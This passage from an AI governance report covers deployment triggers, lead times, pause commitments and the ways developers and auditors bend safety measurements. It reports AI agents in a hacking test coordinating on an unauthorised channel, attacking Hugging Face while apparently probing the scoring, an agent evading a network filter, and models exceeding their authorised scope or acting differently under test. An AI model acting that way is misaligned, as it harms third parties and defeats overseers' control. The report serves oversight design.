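| 4 months, close to later estimates | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours |
| 207 days, close to METR's trend since 2019 | 1.8 times | 8.7 hours |

If the body tested monthly instead, the lead time would fall to four months. With a four-month doubling time, it could then raise the trigger from 5.7 hours to 8 and wait longer before intervening. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies review their controls quarterly or every six months. On the 89-day trend, the horizon would double between quarterly reviews and quadruple between half-yearly ones. Xavier's framework includes triggers that tighten controls automatically, but nobody has tested the framework in practice.

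The formula assumes steady growth, but the measured horizon jumps whenever a developer finishes a much better model. METR's January 2026 table gave 3.6 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview evaluated in March. A trigger at 5.7 hours would have given about a month's warning, and one at 3.8 hours about four months. A body that needs six months should either allow for a large jump or prepare the safeguard in advance so that it needs less warning. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so the body should also avoid setting a threshold at that limit.

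Staged access is easier to control because the developer decides how quickly the number of users grows. If that number doubles every month and the lead time is six months, 64 times as many people will have the model by the time restrictions take effect. Making each doubling a separate stage that lasts at least as long as the lead time limits the growth over that period to a factor of two.

Monitoring after release has to distinguish real changes from chance. The brake in the hospital plan stops new users at 100 attempts a year, or about eight a month. Suppose the true rate is only 50 a year and attempts occur independently. Chance alone will produce eight or more in about 6% of months, so a false alarm within a year is slightly more likely than not. Requiring two such months in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm within a year to about 4%. But if the true rate then doubles to 100, detecting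 the change takes an average of 4.5 months instead of 1.7.

Incident reports can be even slower. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. A trigger based on such reports can help with a harm that builds up over a year, but the body should add the reporting delay to the lead time.

### Releases and harms that leave no time to adjust

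Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. It also loses most of the warning signs that would prompt it to revise the decision, because it can no longer see what people ask the copies to do. Adaptive management is of little use after that, so the developer has to do its learning before release.

Walters advises managers who face an irreversible choice to look for a reversible one with similar effects. Environmental groups wanted power stations on the Hudson River to build cooling towers, at a cost of up to $1 billion, because the stations' water intakes killed young fish. The power companies could instead have shut their nuclear plants for refuelling in the same years, at a cost of several million dollars a year, and seen whether more fish survived. Even a 10% chance of having to build the towers meant an expected cost of up to $100 million, so the companies also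 had a reason to try the experiment.

Before publishing a model, an AI developer could do something similar by letting outside researchers retrain it on the developer's computers and timing how long they take to remove the safeguards. Success would be a much clearer result than failure, because a few researchers working for a month could not match the thousands of people who could spend years retraining the model after publication.

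Some harms are over before a committee could meet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

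The attack ended a week before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so a monthly count of incidents could not have stopped it. A body would need safeguards that act without waiting for it to meet, such as software that disconnects an agent when it contacts an unapproved computer. Limits on customers' access would not have helped either, because the attack came from inside a test. Triggers therefore have to cover what a developer does with a model before release.

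### Publishing plans early and filing them in advance

Triggers for frontier AI are still crude. One response is to publish rough plans and improve them through use. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for this because mature methods could take decades. Nuclear regulators assess a limited set of accidents at plants that already exist, while AI developers must assess harms from systems nobody has built. Waiting for good methods would mean either stopping AI development for a long time or letting it continue without controls.

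Karnofsky compares companies' *if-then commitments*, promises to add a safeguard if a model gains a certain ability, to the first version of a software product. Google DeepMind, for example, described its 2024 framework as exploratory and expected it to change. Karnofsky wants critics to focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether they list and resolve the open questions. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he has an interest in how critics judge such frameworks. His case for speed is still good, because the lead-time calculation shows how quickly a trigger can become outdated. But if critics count revisions, a company gets as much credit for weakening a commitment as for strengthening one.

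The other response is to make plans easier to compare and give organizations a financial reason to follow them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes a public registry of if-then plans. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The plans would be dated and checked for gaps and overlaps. Organizations that filed good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing power. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

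A bond would have to be large to influence a leading developer. If a six-week pause cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose about $530 million at its second-quarter 2026 rate. If the authority had a 50% chance of proving that the company had ignored a trigger, the bond would need to exceed $1 billion for pausing to cost less than ignoring the trigger. Bonds would also encourage companies to file triggers they never expected to reach, so the panel would need some power to reject them.

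Mengesha supports the proposal with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players invested too little when they didn't know where the danger point was. The registry would show each party how the others plan to respond, but not where the danger point is. Mengesha also expects that some organisations may file plans they can't carry out or treat filing as preparation, and that companies or officials may try to control the choice of scenarios. Nobody has set up such a registry for AI, but a first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so the hospital case could serve as a trial. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had rehearsed such a scenario, they might have identified the source of July's attack sooner.

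### Whether triggers bind the companies that write them

Mengesha says developers' policies contain firm commitments to halt when safeguards are missing, and he cites the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy. That description is out of date because version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

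The company defended the change by arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise set the pace. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. The newsletter *Transformer* headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Mengesha criticises an earlier Anthropic proposal that would let a developer lower its safeguards once a rival had passed a capability threshold without them. In his view, this relaxation does nothing to reduce the harm.

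OpenAI did stop work several times in 2026, as its *Path to Astra* and news reports describe.

| Date | What OpenAI reported or had learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking | Paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls |
| 18 August | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
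| 1–3 September | Astra had reached Critical | Began a limited release, with advanced hacking requests blocked in the public version |
| 20–25 September | An agent in training had evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | Stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September (press report) | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved the public release planned for October |

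News agencies disagree about the reason for the September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, linked it to the evaded filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. This matters to a body that wants to base a trigger on the episode, because a signpost for one event might miss the other.

These pauses were expensive, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a model with a known fault from the public. They are evidence that a company will sometimes act against its immediate commercial interest. However, OpenAI also decided when to restart. It said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and outsiders cannot measure that confidence. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but a Senate inquiry cannot order a developer to continue a pause.

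New evidence about Astra arrived after its release had begun. On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version, with its hacking filters switched off, attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own test, published at Astra's launch, had found this tendency stronger in Sol than in Astra. The tests differed, so both results may be right. A body with rules for revision would have had to decide whether the new result was enough to stop expanding the release.

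A company can also pause without having promised to. In August, six months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and suspended some of its riskier training. But most of these pauses followed incidents that had drawn public attention, and they lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if a long pause meant losing its position to a rival.

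### Who may change a trigger

A body will sometimes have good reason to loosen a trigger or threshold. To tell whether it is responding to evidence or relaxing its standards, it can ask whether the change alters its estimate of the harm or the amount of harm it accepts. In the hospital case, the threshold of 10 networks out of 20 came from the break-in formula, with 50 attempts a year, 4% of attackers getting past the safeguards and a limit of one break-in a year. If good records show only 40 attempts a year, the same limit allows the model to break into 1/(40 × 0.04), or 62.5%, of the networks, so the body can raise the threshold to 12. If there are still 50 attempts, raising the threshold to 12 would mean accepting 1.2 break-ins a year.

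The members may decide to accept 1.2, but they should say openly that they are accepting more harm. Anthropic's February change was mostly a decision of this kind. It rested on what rivals might do, and the company had no new evidence that its own models were safer. Anthropic could reply that pausing alone might not make the world safer, which is also a factual claim. But the company said the situation it feared had not happened yet, so its evidence was a forecast.

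With three seats each for developers, regulators and affected groups, the body could use these rules:

| Change | Who decides | Evidence | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a trigger | The regulators, or the developer for its own model | A credible warning | None |
| Loosen it because the estimated harm has fallen | Six of nine members | An outside check, with old and new results for the same models | The full lead time |
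| Accept more harm | Six of nine members, with at least one from each party | A public statement of the new limit and the reasons | The full lead time |
| Suspend it in an emergency | The regulators | A written description of the event | None, but the suspension ends after 30 days |

A new trigger value should apply only to models whose tests begin after the notice period, so that no developer can benefit from a looser trigger for a model that has already crossed the old one. When a company rewords a threshold, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, publishing results under both the old and new wording would also help outsiders see whether models now pass more easily.

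If these rules make a trigger difficult to loosen, a developer will fight harder for a lax one at the start. The body could reduce that pressure by labelling its first triggers provisional and scheduling a review after six months, when five votes would be enough to tighten or loosen them. The members would have to set the review date before the first test results came in.

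## How interested parties bend the measurements, and what limits it

A developer that cannot loosen a trigger may still be able to keep the measured value below it. It can train its model for the test, repeat the test until the result looks good, choose favourable assumptions for the risk estimate, or give outside evaluators too little time to find problems. None of this requires reporting a false number, and people often do it without meaning to deceive. Regulators, campaigners and rival companies also have reasons to want a measurement higher or lower than the true value. The best evidence on the size of these distortions and what reduces them comes from banking, pollution control and medicine.

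### Improving the score instead of the safety

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it to control something. Goodhart's law, as usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A measure is useful because the things that improve it normally improve the goal as well. Once people are rewarded for raising it, they look for the easiest way to do so, which may do little for the goal.

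Suppose the body in the hospital case counts how many skilled testers get attack code despite the safeguards, and the testers use 30 known tricks. The developer could spend a month training the model to resist those 30, or a year making it resist disguised requests in general. The month of training may bring the count to zero. That training has some value, since many criminals use the same tricks, but the count would then overstate the protection against a criminal who invents a new one.

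In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They trained versions of a model on a fixed amount of data, increasing the Arena's share of it from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the gain with human voters could be quite different. This is a fair objection to the figure, but a body's own safety test would also have a limited number of tasks, and a developer that could see them could train for exactly those.

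Volkswagen went much further. For years it sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. About 11 million cars had the software, and some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used a small grant to test three diesel cars on the road with portable measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by 5 to 35 times, while the BMW mostly met it. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and it has since cost the company more than €30 billion. The official laboratories had measured the cars correctly, but under conditions the company could predict. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

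### Publishing the best of many results

Selective reporting can mislead even if every published result is accurate. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared what drug companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration with what appeared in journals. The agency judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, journals never published 22 and published 11 in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the agency had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

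AI developers had a similar freedom on Chatbot Arena, where a company could test several versions of a model, see all the scores and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 unnamed versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release in 2025, and that Google tested 10 between January and March.

The advantage depends on how much of a score is luck. Because only a limited number of people vote, each version's score differs from its true quality by some random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the best score among 10 identical versions will be 1.54σ too high on average, and the best among 27 will be about 2σ too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so σ was about 10, and chance could easily explain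 the gap. With errors of that size, a developer that tested 27 identical versions and published the best score would publish one about 20 points too high on average.

Versions differ in true quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality has a standard deviation of τ and the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of σ, the real share of the lead is on average τ²/(τ² + σ²). With τ and σ both at 10, the best of 10 versions will score about 22 points above the average version, and about 11 of those points will be real. Users benefit from those 11 points, but the rest of the lead should disappear when new people vote.

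This helps explain a dispute over how much private testing is worth. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. The two figures can't both be right for the same spread of scores. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, falling to zero as new votes come in. LMArena counted only the gain from luck, while the simulation used a spread of scores the researchers chose.

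Both sides also had something to gain. Several of the paper's lead authors disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The leaderboard has since become a company, Arena, which by June was earning $100 million a year from selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private versions at, for example, three at a time. Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, but a pre-release score stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. The later votes should remove most of the luck from a public ranking. This approach would not work for a safety test that a developer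 runs privately, because nobody outside repeats the test after the release.

### Choosing convenient assumptions

German banking provides a good natural experiment in what happens when companies estimate their own risks. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. From 2007, large banks could use their own risk models to work out how much capital a loan needed. Supervisors approved these models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under fixed rules. It estimated the chance of default for both kinds of loan, but the estimate affected the capital requirement only for loans under the models.

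In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used loan records from 2008 to 2012 to compare different banks' estimates of the same firm's default risk in the same year. Estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold, which reduced that requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Differences in borrowers' finances could not explain the gap, because the banks were assessing the same firm. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

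The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky. In the smaller sample for which the researchers could calculate interest rates, banks charged an average of 8.8% on these loans, against 7.9% on the loans under fixed rules. The underestimates were larger at banks short of capital and under the version of the rules that gave banks the most discretion. Supervisors had generally approved the better-performing models first, which should have made the model-based estimates more accurate.

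Behn and colleagues found that banks' default estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before. They did not find that banks lowered their estimates for existing loans after switching to the new rules. They compare the greater underestimation in new loans to Goodhart's law and say that their paper is not about outright fraud. For a deployment body, this finding is more worrying than fraud would be, because banks still underestimated the risk after supervisors had examined and approved every model.

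Small adjustments to several inputs can greatly change the result of the break-in formula. Suppose honest estimates are 60 attempts a year, 4% of attackers getting past the safeguards and 50% of networks broken into. That gives 1.2 break-ins a year, above the limit of one. A developer that assumes 50 attempts, 3.5% and 45% gets 0.79. It could defend each figure separately, but together they reduce the estimate by a third. Understating a probability directly, as in the pooling example, is a cruder way to get the same result.

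### Controlling access and money

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI published in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have pushed harder for openness. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

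Epoch later tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version and may have given it more computing power, so Epoch's result doesn't show that the company broke its promise. But outsiders couldn't rule that out, because OpenAI had the answers and had kept its funding quiet. FrontierMath doesn't measure safety, and a hidden tie of this kind would do more damage to a test that decided whether a model was released.

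Companies also control how long outsiders can test a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed on five working days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had already narrowed its work to fit.

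The 3/*n* rule shows roughly what a shorter test can miss. If a team can make 15 independent attempts a day to get past the safeguards, four days without a success are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5%. Twenty days without a success would reduce that limit to 1%.

Evaluators have reasons to accept such terms. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it said in one report that its work with unreleased models and free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. Accenture, which Anthropic chose in September as its first embedded evaluator, also helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses. Neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict, according to NPR.

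These ties show what an evaluator could lose by publishing an unwelcome result. They don't show that any result is wrong, and METR's disclosures are evidence of good faith. The auditors that companies must appoint under the White House accord will have even more to lose, since the companies will also pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on the same problem in American credit ratings. That research compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

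### Regulators, campaigners and rivals

A regulator's bias can change direction once a model is released. Fear of blame makes the regulator strict before release, but afterwards the same fear can make it prefer a low incident count, because every recorded incident suggests that it made the wrong decision.

Chinese air pollution data show how officials may distort measurements to avoid a visible failure. Superiors judged local officials partly on air quality, and local staff handled the readings until the central government introduced monitors that sent their data automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the readings just before and after each switch and found that reported particle levels immediately rose by 35%. Better equipment may explain some of the increase, but the air itself had not suddenly become that much dirtier.

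National regulators also care about their own country's companies. In a later review of bank regulation, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) note that they balance financial stability against domestic competitiveness, which makes international rules harder to agree on. An American or Chinese official who checks a domestic AI developer's risk estimate may likewise weigh safety against competitiveness.

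Campaigners gain members, donations and attention when a danger looks large. In 1995, Greenpeace opposed Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic and claimed that 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board. Shell abandoned the plan. Greenpeace then apologised for a sampling error, and an independent survey found around 100 tonnes. The error may have been honest, but an organisation whose campaign is going well has little reason to check a figure that helps it. A hospital that would receive compensation for each attack involving AI would also have little reason to check figures that help it.

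Rivals gain if a body restricts a competitor's model, and they often have the skills to make a convincing case. Cohere's researchers were right that Arena let companies choose among private results, even if they overstated how much this could raise a score. A body should therefore accept evidence from rivals and campaigners but have someone else repeat the measurement.

Most of the evidence of overstatement comes from single cases, while studies of understatement have covered thousands of loans and hundreds of factories. Overstatement isn't necessarily rarer, but it is harder to study. Banks and factories are legally required to file reports that researchers can compare with later defaults or emissions, whereas campaigners don't have to file their forecasts.

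### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Few reforms of auditing have had as good a test as one in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The auditor therefore worked for the factory it was judging. Duflo and colleagues took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

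- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also repeated readings at some factories that had kept the old system, to check how honestly its auditors had reported. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

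The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. About six months after the last audits, emissions from the factories in the new system were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than those from the other factories, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories in the new system.

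The new fee was 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time, compared with the 24,000 rupees that factories in the old system said they paid. Most of the difference was the cost of doing the work. The old price was too low to cover sampling and laboratory tests, so many auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported. The repeat measurements cost extra.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they think the parts depend on each other. For instance, random assignment would do little if a factory could still bribe an auditor whom nobody checked. Factories also had good reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the trial. Auditors did not become fully honest. At factories in the new system, 39% of their particle readings still fell just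 below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

An AI version could pay evaluators from a levy and choose them at random from a list of qualified groups. NPR reports that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, so the list for biological weapons might have only four groups. Even with four, random selection would mean that a lenient report couldn't help an evaluator win its next contract.

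Measurements are harder to repeat for AI than for factory emissions. Gujarat's auditors and engineers used the same equipment and procedures, but AI evaluators often invent their own tests and may honestly disagree. If their pay depended on agreement, they might all choose the same familiar test and miss a new danger. The body paying them could limit the accuracy bonus to standard tests and pay a flat fee for exploratory work.

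The fees would be small. Repeating a fifth of the 3,000 hours of safeguard tests in the hospital case would take 600 hours and cost $120,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. Developers would probably object much more to the delay, because giving SecureBio 20 working days instead of four would have added about three weeks.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Problem | Remedy | Tested outside frontier AI | Used for frontier AI | Main cost |
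|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the test | Withheld test sets | Machine-learning competitions | On some benchmarks | Writing new tasks |
| Publishing only good results | Registering tests beforehand | Medical trials | Not as a general requirement | Enforcement |
| Auditors who depend on the client | Random assignment and pooled pay | Gujarat | No known case | Higher fees and a levy |
| Inaccurate readings | Duplicate measurement | Gujarat, as part of the package | Sometimes, with the company's consent | A second team and more time |
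| Convenient assumptions | A minimum based on a standard formula | Bank regulation, without a controlled trial | No known case | Less credit for real differences in risk |
| Hiding results | Penalties for concealment | Medical trials, with weak enforcement | In some state laws | Investigations and lawsuits |
| Improving a single indicator | Several indicators of different kinds | Bank regulation, without a controlled trial | In part | More tests and conflicting results |

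Withheld test sets have a good record in competitions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) covers more than 100 contests in which entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one hidden dataset, while a second hidden dataset decided the winner. Scores on the two were usually close, so the repeated checking had done little harm. Public tests are easier for models to learn. When Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a well-known school arithmetic test, some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, though the leading models' accuracy changed little.

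Outsiders cannot check a hidden test for faulty tasks, which have been common in public programming tests. A testing body could replace five of its 20 private hospital networks for each new model and publish the old five for outsiders to check.

Registration addresses selective reporting by having the developer file its test plan and pass criterion before testing starts. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Researchers reported a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, after they had begun to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

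A register also needs somebody to enforce it. American law requires many medical researchers to post their results within a year of finishing a trial. DeVito and colleagues (2020) found that only 41% of more than 4,000 trials had met the deadline, and the government had not yet fined anyone. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight of AI under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

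Penalties for concealment, like the bonds for ignored triggers, have to allow for the chance that nobody catches the developer. If hiding a bad result is worth $50 million to a developer and a body repeats 20% of tests, the fine has to exceed $250 million to make hiding it unprofitable. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic earned every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Heavy penalties aren't enough on their own either. Gujarat's regulator could already strip dishonest auditors of their licences, but hardly anyone had checked their readings. A body with limited powers should therefore put its effort into more checks, or into protecting employees who report what their company has hidden.

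Bank regulators responded to convenient assumptions by limiting how far a bank's own models could lower its capital requirement. Under the latest international standard, those models can't bring the bank's total risk-weighted assets, on which the requirement depends, below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. A deployment body could publish its own figures for the break-in formula and apply a similar minimum to each developer's estimate. If the body's figures gave 1.2 break-ins a year, a developer could claim no fewer than 0.87. That would penalise a developer whose safeguards really were twice as good as usual, just as the old fixed rules penalised banks with safe borrowers. The body could allow a lower figure when an outside team had repeated the developer's measurements.

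Using several indicators helps only if no single shortcut improves them all. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing any one test. Its chance of passing three unrelated tests is 2.7%. But if all three reuse the same 30 tricks and the developer has trained the model on them, the chance may still be close to 30%. The control indicator in the hospital case should therefore be paired with a different kind of measure, such as the share of legitimate security requests the model refuses. A developer could improve the first by making the model refuse everything, but that would make the second worse.

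In the German loans, the interest that banks charged was a better guide to defaults than the risk they reported, because a bank that set its rates too low would lose its own money. AI developers also make private decisions that depend on how dangerous they believe a model to be, such as how much insurance to buy and which employees may use it without supervision. As another check, a body could ask to see these decisions alongside the official risk estimate. If a developer called a model's hacking ability minor but let only 20 of its own engineers use it, the hospital representative could ask why.
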